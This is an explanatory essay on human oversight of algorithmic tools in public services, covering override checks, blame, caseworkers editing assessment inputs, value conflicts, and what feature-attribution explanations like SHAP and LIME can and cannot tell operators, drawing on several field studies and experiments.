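Many agencies check finished cases. An agency that checks only overrides learns how often its staff are wrong when they disagree with the system, but not how often they are wrong when they agree.

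Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Caseworkers override 50 of them, correcting 40 wrong recommendations and changing 10 correct ones to wrong decisions. Quality staff review only those 50 files and report that a fifth of the overrides were mistakes. Nobody reviews the other 950 files, which contain 60 wrong decisions. The overrides reduced the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 70, but the report makes them look harmful. A random sample of all the files would have given managers a fairer view of the overrides.

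Concern about such checks came up in a study of Avola, software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city assess applications for welfare benefits. Avola applies written eligibility rules to an applicant's data and makes no predictions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) compared what the city publishes about Avola in its register of algorithms with interviews, internal documents and workshops. The eight participants were four municipal staff, two people from ombudsman's offices and two from civil society organisations. None were caseworkers.

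According to the city's register, Avola makes no decisions automatically and the caseworker has the final say. The city's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights included a question about error metrics. The answer was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The researchers acknowledge that the supplier may have tested the software more thoroughly.

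A legal adviser from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, and what De Troya and colleagues say about those conditions is conjecture. They suggest that caseworkers may be short of time, may have to write a report to justify disagreeing with Avola, and may have quality staff checking whether the disagreement was justified. They also describe a hypothetical case in which an official database is out of date, Avola wrongly recommends refusal, and the caseworker accepts this because she believes that software which simply applies the law can't be wrong. The city would find it hard to rule out such a failure because it doesn't track errors.

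### Targets and blame

A speed target affects overrides even if it isn't about them. A caseworker who has to close 12 cases in an eight-hour day has 40 minutes for each, and a 15-minute override form takes up more than a third of that. A target for agreement with the system affects overrides more directly. Some workers said Allegheny's monthly meetings about overrides had a similar effect, but a comparison of offices with and without such meetings would be stronger evidence.

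Blame adds the kind of penalty that McLaughlin and Spiess describe. Suppose the caseworker expects criticism if she overrides a correct recommendation, but none if she accepts a wrong one, because she can blame the system. If the criticism feels as bad as another 60 minutes of work, a wrong override is now as bad for her as 120 minutes of work. The table shows how confident she must be before she will override.

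| | No form | 15-minute form for overrides only | 15-minute form for every decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blame | 50% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Blame for wrong overrides only | 66.7% | 75% | 66.7% |
| Equal blame for wrong overrides and wrong acceptances | 50% | 56.3% | 50% |

If operators must give reasons for every decision, an override no longer takes extra paperwork, but they still face more blame for a mistaken override than for accepting the system's mistake. To remove that difference, managers would have to treat both errors as equally serious. They would first have to find the mistakes that operators accepted, which they can't do if they check only the overrides.

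Fear of blame can also lead operators to override the system. Saxena and Guha (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* that child protection agencies get severe criticism both when they harm children by removing them and when they fail to protect a child who later dies. If a worker leaves a child at home because of a low score and the child comes to harm, the score may do little to protect her from blame. She may therefore override low scores readily but high scores hardly ever, a pattern the agency would miss if it looked only at her overall override rate.

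Most of the evidence on blame comes from what people say about it. Virginia judges, for example, said they valued a low score as a second opinion. Researchers could test the effect of blame more directly by telling some operators that managers will review only mistaken overrides, telling others that managers will review every kind of mistake, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

### Editing the inputs when the service isn't there

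An operator who is sure a recommendation is wrong may still have nothing better to offer. Saxena and Guha studied this problem at a private non-profit agency that provides child welfare services for Wisconsin. Over two years, Saxena observed 80 team meetings, and the researchers interviewed 20 staff, most of them experienced.

The state requires the agency to use an algorithm based on the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS). The assessment has 104 items and began as a structured way for professionals to discuss a child's needs and plan care. The algorithm uses the same answers to recommend mental health services, choose the level of foster care from 1 to 5, and set the payment to foster parents. Caseworkers complete the assessment within 30 days of a child's arrival or move to a new home, and every six months after that.

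The algorithm doesn't account for which homes have room. It may recommend a residential centre for a child with severe needs when the centres are full. Caseworkers then change the scores so the child can go to a group home or foster home, even if that home isn't equipped to look after her. Everyone the researchers interviewed said most placement decisions depended mainly on which good foster homes were available.

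Caseworkers also raise scores to keep a placement going. The payment falls when a child's behaviour improves, so foster parents who help a child recover earn less. Good foster homes are scarce and repeated moves harm children, so caseworkers may exaggerate a child's needs to keep the payment up. Some foster parents also press for the rate they got for a previous child. CANS also covers only the past 30 days. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. Staff expected this and edited the scores in advance.

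Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", the extra labour staff put in to get a disrupted process working again. Case managers have about 20 cases each and do this work on top of their visits, assessments and court hearings. New case managers learn from experienced colleagues how to raise a payment without attracting attention.

When a caseworker edits a child's scores to change the recommendation, she overrides the system, but the records show that she followed it. Her edit may be the best thing for the child, but the agency's records no longer reflect children's needs. If residential centres are full and caseworkers lower the scores of children who need a place, the records will show fewer such children, and the state will see less reason to pay for more places. A written override that gave "no place available" as the reason would record the shortage and give the state more reason to pay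 for places.

### Training

Training can help an operator judge how likely a recommendation is to be wrong, though it can't create a place in a residential centre. Staff in Allegheny had to work out for themselves how the model behaved, and would have benefited from an accurate account of it. The Wisconsin caseworkers were certified in completing CANS but had no training in what to do when the algorithm's recommendation conflicted with the approach to care that the agency had taught them.

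Training for newer tools may be worse. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 practitioners, policymakers and other specialists about AI in UK public services between June and August 2025. Two participants from local government said staff had no formal AI training, so they taught themselves in secret. One said her council's AI policy was full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Others said colleagues were pasting confidential case notes into public chatbots, which national guidance forbids.

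Agencies soon lose the benefit of even good training if staff leave. Most case managers at the Wisconsin agency quit within two years, and a programme director said the only recruits available were recent graduates. These recruits probably find it hardest to tell when a recommendation doesn't fit a family, which would help explain why less experienced hotline workers followed scores more closely.

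### Green's argument against relying on the operator

Ben Green, co-author of the online experiment on bail and loans, thinks governments should stop treating the operator as their main safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents, of which 23 were laws or bills, 8 were official guidance, and 10 concerned two controversial types of risk tool in the US, one used in criminal justice and the other in Allegheny's hotline.

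Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction, such as a judge's decision whether to follow a risk score. Governments like such oversight because it promises both the consistency of software and a person's attention to individual circumstances. It works only if the person can spot bad predictions and knows when to depart from them. According to Green, the great majority of research suggests people can't do this reliably.

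If he is right, a requirement for human oversight can make matters worse. It reassures legislators and the public, so agencies can adopt flawed tools that they would otherwise have had to defend. When a tool causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who made the final decision, even if she had little time and no real way to detect the error.

Green proposes conditions for using algorithms and doesn't conclude that software should decide alone. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. It would need evidence that the planned form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Under his proposal, the agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. The agency would publish its justification and could start using the algorithm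 only after democratic review and approval.

His claim about people's abilities is harder to defend as a general rule. The Allegheny study of miscalculated scores and the larger Colorado trial both count against it, though neither shows that operators elsewhere would do as well. The point about blame doesn't depend on average performance, because an operator who catches nine errors out of ten can still be blamed for the tenth.

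### Authority, time and support

One reply to Green is that operators often fail because agencies give them a duty without the means to carry it out. On this view, if a caseworker has 10 minutes per case and must fill in a form each time she disagrees with the system, her performance is weak evidence of what she could do with an hour and a colleague to consult.

The Wisconsin agency offers such support through 7ei ("seven essential ingredients"), a tool it developed itself and that its staff use alongside CANS. Teams score a family on seven areas, such as the child's relationships and the carers' capacity to cope, and supervisors track changes in the scores. If the score for a child's ability to regulate emotions falls, the team consults a clinical supervisor and agrees on further steps.

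The agency spent a lot on making 7ei work. It trained staff in how trauma affects children's behaviour, gave them specialist supervisors, and set up meetings where experienced colleagues helped frontline workers with their cases. Only one person on each team learned the detailed scoring rules and ran the meeting, so the others could focus on discussing the child. Staff spoke well of the tool, and Saxena and Guha report that it led to better outcomes for families. But their study relied on meetings and interviews, which can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training and supervision. 7ei also gives no single recommendation to accept or reject, so it largely avoids the problem of overrides rather than solving it.

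Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, propose that agencies write the conditions for oversight into their software contracts. A contract could require an override button for every recommendation, a record of both the recommendation and the final decision, a way to pass on uncertain cases, training, and limits on how much users must take in when time is short. Typical users would test all this before the agency accepted the product. The proposal is untested, and the researchers warn that time pressure can make oversight unusable even when it technically exists. A good acceptance test would therefore include some deliberate mistakes and as many cases as staff handle on an ordinary day.

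However, a contract with a supplier won't provide more caseworkers or change habits. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that managers' rules take effect only to the extent that they become part of everyday practice. His cases come from industrial maintenance, but the point applies to public agencies too. An office could abolish its override form, and new staff might still copy colleagues who never overrode anything. Somebody would have to keep checking how staff worked, but the German officials interviewed by Schmitz and colleagues said that their agencies rarely treated oversight as a continuing task once a project had been approved.

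This reply to Green is partly compatible with his proposal. He would allow a form of oversight that an agency could show to be effective, and the Colorado trial is the kind of evidence he asks for. The remaining disagreement is about whether an agency must wait until it has such evidence, as Green proposes. The case for waiting is strong when a wrong decision could make someone lose a home or a child, and weaker when staff currently make the same decisions badly without help.

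### Checking what generative AI writes

An operator can check a score without repeating the calculation, by comparing it with what she knows about the family. Checking the summaries and analyses that generative AI produces takes a different kind of work.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review makes little sense for many tasks given to general-purpose AI. An officer who receives a risk score still adds context and decides what to do, but a model that writes an analysis does the officer's own job. To find a mistake in the analysis, she must already know the right one or work it out herself, in which case the model has saved her little time. They conclude that a police force can't have both the full time saving and meaningful oversight, and they want forces to stop using general-purpose AI in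 operations until there is evidence about how it performs on specific police tasks.

Lyu and colleagues heard about a near miss in social care. A social worker had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary "called out something completely different". The participant who described this said the client might not have got the right care plan if the social worker hadn't read it.

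How much time automation saves after a proper check depends on the task. Suppose a social worker needs 30 minutes to read an assessment and 20 minutes to summarise it. If a model writes the summary and she spends 5 minutes skimming it, she saves 45 minutes. If she also reads the assessment to find out whether the model left out something important, she saves only 15. Relins and Birks therefore go too far if they mean that careful review always cancels the benefit. Some checks are quick, such as looking up a date on a page that the summary cites. Omissions take longer to find because she has to read the original.

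A busy social worker has little incentive to check every AI-generated summary fully. If one summary in twenty contains a serious mistake, and catching it is worth 60 minutes to her, a check is worth 3 minutes of her time. If a better model makes such a mistake in one summary in a hundred, a check is worth about half a minute. A client who gets the wrong care plan still loses just as much, so an agency that wants full checks has to set aside time for them rather than leave each employee to find it.

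The way councils measure AI's benefits may discourage full checks. Participants told Lyu and colleagues that councils usually count the hours AI saves but rarely discuss error rates or time spent redoing work. By that measure, the social worker who skims gets three times as much benefit from AI as the one who reads the assessment. People working in services for children with special educational needs also described a "liability mismatch", in which the person formally responsible for overseeing AI lacks the authority or ability to act. A council could start by timing full checks on a sample of summaries, recording the mistakes they uncover, and subtracting the checking time from the savings it reports.

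## How public employees settle conflicts between values

Even with enough time and no override form to fill out, an operator can face a case in which she can't do everything the agency expects. Public administration researchers have long studied how governments and their employees deal with such conflicts, but most of this research isn't about algorithms.

Suppose an employment service's software recommends no course for a former warehouse worker who looks after his disabled daughter, because jobseekers with care duties have found work less often after a course. His caseworker thinks a bookkeeping course would help him. The classes take place during school hours, and local firms hire part-time bookkeepers. But the office has 20 places this quarter and about 60 people who could benefit from one, so if he gets a place, somebody else has to wait.

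### Weighing the values

One option is to balance the conflicting values against each other. Thacher and Rein (2004) note in *Managing value conflict in public policy* that researchers have usually described government's response to such conflicts as a trade-off. The weighted formula that Tschiatschek and colleagues proposed is one example.

The caseworker might estimate that the course would raise her client's chance of finding work by 15 percentage points and the next applicant's by 20. She should give her client the place if she thinks fair access for carers is worth more than the 5-point difference, but nobody has told her how much weight to give fair access.

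There may be no correct figure for how much one value is worth relative to another. In *Value-Based Governance*, De Graaf (2025) defends value pluralism, the view that some values share no common scale and that no higher value can settle every conflict between them. People can still choose and give reasons, much as they choose between earning money and seeing friends without putting a price on friendship. De Graaf cites ethnographic studies in which public employees didn't treat values as if they shared a scale.

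Thacher and Rein describe three other strategies and argue that each can be rational in some institutions, even when the values can't be converted into one another. They wrote about public policy in general, so applying their strategies to an algorithm's recommendation is an inference from older theory. A strategy may also keep an office running without being fair to its clients.

### Separating responsibilities

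An agency can make different people or units responsible for different values, which is called a firewall. The caseworker would then speak only for her client. She would write a request for a place on the course, and a panel that never meets clients would compare it with other requests and decide. If the panel refused, the jobseeker would miss the course but would know that his caseworker had argued for him.

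Clients whose caseworkers write weak requests would be at a disadvantage. The panel might also miss something that would be obvious in an interview, and the caseworker would have little reason to think about the other applicants.

A child welfare rule shows how this can go wrong. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at the Wisconsin agency where caseworkers edited children's assessments, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. The state required staff to complete a checklist of signs of sex trafficking for foster children over 10. If they ticked three "at-risk" signs or a single, more serious sign, they had to refer the child to a specialist team, which assigned a new case manager.

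The specialists received many referrals that didn't need their expertise, which left them less time for those that did. Children could also lose a case manager they trusted. One case manager said colleagues had asked whether a teenager's long-term boyfriend was her pimp. The case manager knew the girl well and saw no need for a referral, but the checklist made it hard to use that knowledge. The researchers don't use Thacher and Rein's categories, but the rule separated responsibility for trafficking risk from responsibility for the relationship with the child.

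### Alternating between values

An agency can also emphasise one value for a time and then the other, which Thacher and Rein call cycling. The employment office might give this quarter's places to the people with the best predicted results and reserve half of next quarter's for people with care duties. The caseworker would tell her client to wait three months. This approach would disadvantage people who lost their jobs at the wrong time of year.

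An office could fall into the same pattern without planning to. Caseworkers might approve exceptions to the software's recommendations until fewer people found work after their courses. Managers might then tell them to follow the software until carers complained. Alternating is easier to defend when a delay does little lasting harm. A jobseeker can often start a course in the spring instead of the winter, but a child in danger can't wait until an agency's priorities change. None of the fieldwork described here recorded an office alternating this way over an algorithm's recommendations.

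### Reasoning from similar cases

Thacher and Rein's remaining strategy, traditionally called casuistry, is to collect cases of similar conflicts and consult them when a new one comes up. Suppose the office has notes on 12 earlier carers who got a course against the software's recommendation. The classes fitted around care duties for eight of them, and six of those eight finished. The classes didn't fit for the other four, and only one finished. The warehouse worker's daughter is at school during the classes, so he resembles the first eight, and the caseworker approves the course.

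Another applicant still has to wait, but the caseworker can give both applicants a reason, and she doesn't have to decide what fair access is worth in general. She needs earlier caseworkers to have recorded what they decided and why. She can't learn much about completion rates from only 12 cases. Precedents can also preserve old prejudices. If the office has made exceptions only for mothers, a caseworker who relies on its files may wrongly conclude that a father's case is different.

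Fieldwork shows that caseworkers consult one another. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, cite research by Ammitzbøll Flügge and colleagues on job placement in Denmark, where caseworkers make decisions together. They also cite De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that child protection workers sought a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation they thought was wrong. A supervisor may well remember similar cases, but asking her is less systematic than consulting a collection of past cases.

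### Stewart's additions

In *Value conflict and policy change*, Stewart (2006) described six types of response to value conflict, adding bias, incrementalism and hybridisation to Thacher and Rein's list. She argued that governments need to choose between values without causing too much disruption, and that this need explains many patterns of stability and change in policy.

Bias here means that an organisation favours one value so consistently that people stop seriously considering the other. If the employment office judges itself only by how many people find work after a course, the caseworker may accept the recommendation without asking whether carers are getting a fair chance. Her client misses out, and no one in the office recognises the conflict.

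Under incrementalism, an agency changes its emphasis in small steps. The office might set aside two of the 20 places for carers this quarter and add more places if those carers do well. The caseworker could nominate her client, but if ten carers applied, the office would turn eight away while it gathered evidence.

Hybridisation keeps two arrangements based on different values side by side. The office might fill 16 places by the software's ranking and let caseworkers nominate people for the other four. The caseworker would then have an official way to help her client, but the office would have to run two procedures, and four people would lose places they would have got under the ranking alone.

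A caseworker can't introduce most of these arrangements herself. For example, she can nominate someone for a reserved place only if her managers have created one. If they haven't, she still has to do something when the jobseeker arrives for his appointment.

### Coping with the client in the room

*Coping During Public Service Delivery* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on how teachers, social workers and other frontline employees deal with the stress of serving clients. It groups their coping practices, such as bending or breaking rules for a client, into families according to whether the employee moves towards clients, away from them or against them. Moving towards a client means trying to meet the client's needs, sometimes at the employee's own expense. Moving away means avoiding or rationing contact, and moving against means confronting the client, for example by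 applying the rules rigidly.

The caseworker could move towards her client by using her own time after work to call colleges until one agreed to take an extra student. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the EU's summary of a research project on how civil servants cope, includes a questionnaire that treats such overtime as a way of coping. Respondents report whether they skip breaks, work on their days off or work for clients during holidays.

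She could also delete his care duties from the record so that the software recommended a course. That too would be moving towards the client, but another applicant would lose the place and have no way of finding out why.

She might move away from her client by telling him that the course was full and booking his next appointment for six weeks later. Or she might move against him by reading out the recommendation and refusing to discuss it. He would be worse off either way, and he might never learn that she thought the course would help.

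Tummers and colleagues found that frontline workers often moved towards clients, even under stressful conditions. This tendency could help the jobseeker but disadvantage the people behind him on the list. The research covered public services in general, so it does not establish how often operators respond to an algorithm in this way.

Coping also differs from a considered choice between values. The caseworker might send her client away because she thinks someone else needs the course more, or because she has five more files to close that day. Tummers and colleagues conclude that profession, workload and discretion all matter to how people cope. A later review, *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), found that most coping behaviours were associated with organisational and environmental factors, while personal factors were not associated with most of them. These associations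 don't prove what causes the behaviour, but a manager who discovers that caseworkers are changing records would do well to look at their waiting lists and rules before blaming the caseworkers themselves.

### Putting one aim first in Toronto

*The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how workers choose between values, in this case in Toronto's homelessness service. The researchers interviewed 31 staff and observed 21 for about 60 hours. Over three months they visited eight service providers, including a call centre, a street outreach group and several shelters.

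The city uses its own standard assessment to record clients' needs, and this part of the process involves no predictive risk score. The study therefore examines how workers collect data that an algorithm might use, not how they respond to recommendations. The researchers identified three aims that sometimes conflicted: matching people with services, respecting their privacy and their choices about what to disclose, and recording characteristics such as race and gender so that the city could direct housing to priority groups.

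Most providers could see only the services their own organisation had given a client. This protected privacy, but people had to answer the same questions at each new place. Callers rarely got a bed on their first attempt, and if they called again after 24 hours, the call centre had to ask the main questions again. Some became frustrated and gave inconsistent answers. One worker recalled an upset white client who said he was Black. The city trains staff to record what clients tell them, so its database can contain different races or genders for the same person.

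Workers dealt with these conflicts by asking which aim should come first to help the client immediately. In one case, a person arrived at a shelter from hospital, visibly weak and struggling with the stairs, but reported no medical problems. The worker recorded that answer so that the client could go to bed, and expected a housing worker to ask again after building some trust with the client.

The client got a bed without having to discuss an illness. But if nobody followed up, the client would bear the risk of staying in a shelter whose records showed no health problem. The worker put privacy first and left the search for the right support until later. This resembles cycling within a single case, but that is an interpretation that Moon and colleagues don't make. Supervisors recruited some of the participants, and the researchers didn't count how often workers made each choice.

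Moon and colleagues also cite earlier research by Karusala and colleagues on homelessness services that did use risk scores. When a client's score didn't match a worker's view of the client's vulnerability, the worker sometimes reassessed the client to justify a particular service. The reassessment could be manipulation, but it could also correct a mistake. Some common assessments rely on what clients say about themselves, and a very vulnerable person may not explain her needs well the first time. A reviewer would need to know which answers changed and why to tell a correction from manipulation.

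### Conflicts that designers settle in advance

Workers in Toronto could decide which aim to put first, but when software applies fixed rules, its designers may have made that choice before a caseworker opens the file. For *Automated decision-making and good administration*, Roehl (2023) interviewed 11 senior officials, 17 mid-level managers and 15 senior consultants in Danish government between July 2018 and April 2019 to examine how they thought about such choices. Their experience covered systems that only assist staff, such as those for unemployment benefits and child protection, and fully automated ones, such as those for housing benefits.

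Roehl asked interviewees what came to mind about automated decisions and "good administration", meaning the rules and norms meant to make official decisions correct and legitimate. He grouped their answers under six values. The table lists some of the benefits and risks they described.

| Value | Possible benefit of automation | Possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Carefulness | Similar cases get the same treatment | Software uses poor data or ignores a duty to consider individual circumstances |
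| Respect for individual rights | Fewer employees see personal data | Agencies process too much data and monitor whole groups |
| Professionalism | Managers can check quality systematically | Staff lack the skills to judge the data |
| Trustworthiness | Decisions are more predictable and impartial | Staff can't explain a decision |
| Responsiveness | Agencies pay more attention to feedback on usability | Unusual cases get less attention |
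| Empowerment | People get personalised advice | People who struggle with digital services lose access |

The jobseeker's case involves a conflict within one of these values, carefulness, which covers both equal treatment and attention to individual circumstances. If the software marks down everyone with care duties by the same amount, it treats carers alike but doesn't account for his classes fitting into the school day. The designers chose this consistency for the whole country, so the caseworker can make an exception for him but can't change how the software treats other carers.

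One official gave Roehl an example of a choice made in advance. The designers of a benefit scheme based its automated calculations on a national income database, although "we knew those data are not always correct". People whose income was wrongly recorded would bear the consequences. An employee might correct an individual error if she learned of it, but she couldn't change which data the scheme used.

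Interviewees disagreed about how much discretion was worth keeping. Some feared that automation would remove choices that lawmakers had meant officials to make case by case. Others thought that some of this discretion existed only because lawmakers had failed to define important terms, such as who counts as a person's partner. Software needs a definition, so automation can force lawmakers to settle a question they had left to caseworkers. A definition has more democratic authority than a caseworker's opinion, but people whose lives don't fit it may be worse off.

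Roehl concludes that agencies should expect risks to good administration whenever they automate decisions, but that the benefits depend on managers' active attention. His study is good evidence of the conflicts that managers and consultants recognise. He recruited participants through his own contacts and their recommendations, and included no frontline staff or members of the public, so the study can't establish how caseworkers settle these conflicts.

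### Recorded exceptions and changed answers

If the caseworker decides that her client should have the course, she can record an exception or change his data. He benefits equally either way, but the method matters to everyone else because it determines whether anyone can review her decision.

| What the caseworker does | What the record contains | What a manager can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the course as an exception and gives her reason | A recommendation against the course, her decision and the reason | The software may underrate carers whose classes fit around their duties |
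| Asks a panel for a place | Her request and the panel's answer | How many carers want a course and how many get one |
| Deletes his care duties | A recommendation for the course, which she accepted | Nothing about the conflict, and the software appears to have been right |
| Persuades him not to apply | No request | Nothing, and fewer people appear to want the course |

Fieldwork has documented both open and hidden practices at the Wisconsin child welfare agency. Caseworkers there write detailed notes on each family and share them with parents' lawyers, the district attorney's office and the judge. If a caseworker explains a decision in those notes, others can dispute the reasons. But staff also changed children's assessment scores to raise payments to foster parents, and anyone who saw only the final scores would have had no explanation to dispute.

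One supervisor told Saxena and colleagues that case managers and even supervisors were "pressured into scoring children higher". In 18 of the 20 interviews, participants expressed frustration that the scoring tool left them so little discretion. That figure doesn't establish how many people changed scores.

Changing a client's data can also harm people who aren't yet clients. In a hypothetical example, 100 jobseekers with care duties take a course and 35 find work. Caseworkers had deleted the care duties from the records of 20 of the most promising, of whom 15 found work. The records now show only 80 carers, of whom 20 found work, so their success rate appears to be 25 per cent instead of 35. If the service trains its next model on these records, the model will underestimate carers' prospects and may recommend even fewer courses for them. None of the studies described here measured this effect,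 but it follows from removing successful people from a group's records.

A caseworker may still have an understandable reason to hide an exception. If she records it, her manager may refuse it, or close the course to carers once enough exceptions appear. Her client would then lose the place because the caseworker was honest. But the applicant who would otherwise have got that place also has a claim to it, and can't challenge a decision that looks like the software's recommendation.

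Agencies can give staff less reason to make hidden changes. The Wisconsin agency's leaders chose not to combine the scores from 7ei, the agency's own assessment tool, into a single index because they thought staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to one number. The state, by contrast, had tied foster parents' payments to its mandatory assessment. An employment service could let caseworkers request a course, whatever the software recommends, as long as they give a reason. The caseworker could then leave her client's care duties in the record and explain why they wouldn't stop him from attending.

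## What explaining a score does for the operator

If software lowers a client's score because of his care duties, his caseworker can argue that they won't keep him from taking a course only if she knows they affected the score. Many tools don't show which factors lowered a score. Allegheny's screeners, for example, see a number from 1 to 20 but not how the model calculated it.

Tschiatschek and colleagues list four parts of a decision that an agency could explain: the algorithm's prediction, its recommendation, the operator's effect on the final decision, and the resulting change in society. Most existing methods produce output explanations, which are accounts of why the system gave a particular score or recommendation. Explaining the agency's aims and the combined effect of operators' decisions requires other methods and information from outside the model.

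### One case or the whole model

A local explanation shows why the model produced one output, such as a jobseeker's score of 0.37. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, including which inputs usually matter most and where it tends to go wrong. An adviser can use a local explanation to check an individual case, and a global one to help her decide which cases deserve a closer look.

Overseers with many cases and little time may need global explanations more. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science student tests that an AI had graded. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they could use what they knew of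 the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded. The workshops collected opinions and designs on paper, so they can't show that a global explanation would have helped participants catch more errors.

### How a feature attribution works

A feature attribution is a local explanation that divides a prediction among the inputs behind it. Suppose an employment service's model gives the 54-year-old bookbinder a 0.37 chance of finding work within three months. The service recommends a course only for people who score at least 0.40, so it doesn't recommend one for her. Her adviser opens the explanation and sees this:

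| Input | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: average for all jobseekers | | 0.50 |
| Age | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Care duties | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| Recent training | +0.05 | 0.37 |

One widely used method, SHAP, calculates each contribution by adding the inputs one at a time and recording how the prediction changes. The change can depend on the order. Suppose the model treats care duties as a bigger obstacle for older people. If SHAP adds age first, age lowers the prediction by 0.08 and care duties then lower it by 0.10. If it adds care duties first, they lower the prediction by 0.06 and age lowers it by 0.12. SHAP averages the two orders:

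$$\phi_{\text{age}} = \frac{-0.08-0.12}{2} = -0.10, \qquad \phi_{\text{care}} = \frac{-0.10-0.06}{2} = -0.08$$

Recent training adds 0.05 in any order. A model with many inputs has too many orders to try, so the software usually estimates the average.

Another common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple formula to the results and uses the formula's weights as the explanation. For text, either method can highlight the words that affected the prediction most.

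To find out what the bookbinder would score without care duties, the adviser has to change her record and run the model again. An adviser might instead add 0.08 to her score of 0.37 and get 0.45. This can be wrong because the 0.08 is an average over different orders of adding the factors to the calculation, and it compares her with the average jobseeker, who may also have some chance of being a carer.

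### What the adviser can and can't learn from it

The bookbinder's sister has taken over their father's care, so the entry for care duties is out of date. The explanation leads the adviser to notice this and correct the entry. The model then returns a score of, say, 0.47, and the software recommends the course. The adviser and the service had the same aim throughout, and the only problem was the outdated entry.

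The adviser can also notice relevant facts that are missing from the list. A firm near the bookbinder's home would hire her for its payroll office after retraining, but no input covers that. This gives the adviser a specific reason to depart from the recommendation. To know that a fact is missing, she has to see all the inputs, because a screen that lists only the three largest contributions may leave out a fact that the model used.

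The former warehouse worker, by contrast, really does look after his disabled daughter. If his explanation also shows −0.08 for care duties, the figure correctly describes the model, but whether care duties should count against him is a separate question. Carers may have found work less often because classes clashed with school hours, or because employers turned them away. An agency that wants to widen carers' access to work might treat either as a reason to give him more help.

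His caseworker also cannot work out from the attribution whom the policy is meant to help. One service might reserve courses for people who score above 0.40 because it wants quick results, while another might reserve them for people below 0.40 because they are the least likely to manage without help. The same model could give him 0.37 with the same attribution at both services, and only the second would offer him a course. Explaining the recommendation as well would show the caseworker the cut-off and which side of it qualifies, but not why managers chose them.

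### Good reasons for bad advice

Designers hope that operators will reject a recommendation when they see that the reason for it is weak. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a US law school admission test.

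The researchers picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person working alone, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Many earlier experiments had used an AI that was much more accurate than the people. In one, participants spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone reached 87 per cent, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers.

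Explaining the AI's recommendations didn't significantly improve people's accuracy on any of the three tasks, compared with showing only the recommendation and the AI's confidence in it. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation, they were right 88 per cent of the time. Highlights that one of the researchers picked by hand did no better than the software's.

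On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more willing to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy therefore rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out in the averages. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, by 5 per cent compared with showing confidence alone. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants had learned to rely on the AI less.

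Doubting a recommendation helps operators only if they can find a better answer. In the same study, highlighting the case for both answers whenever the AI was unsure led people to agree with its uncertain advice less often, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

An adviser may be in a stronger position than these participants because she has interviewed the client, whereas they spent about 17 seconds on a review and had only the same text as the AI. But the experiment still gives agencies a reason to be careful with satisfaction surveys. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw hand-picked explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, although the explanations didn't make them significantly more accurate.

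### Overrides prompted by a suspicion of bias

Explanations can also make people reject advice, though not necessarily the bad advice. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked online participants to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Two models, one relying on gendered words and the other on words relevant to the job, gave identical recommendations, with errors that followed gender stereotypes. Participants saw either highlights of the words one model relied on or no explanation.

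Participants who saw gendered words highlighted thought the system less fair, and people who thought it unfair overrode it more often. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points between the two kinds of highlights. But participants were no better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, and their accuracy was about the same in all groups.

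Their overrides still changed who the errors affected. Suppose a model mislabels 15 of 50 female professors as teachers, but only 5 of 50 male professors. Participants suspect bias and change ten women from teacher to professor, of whom five are professors and five are teachers. The number of mislabelled female professors falls from 15 to 10, which halves the gap with men. But five female teachers are now mislabelled as professors, so the total number of errors stays the same.

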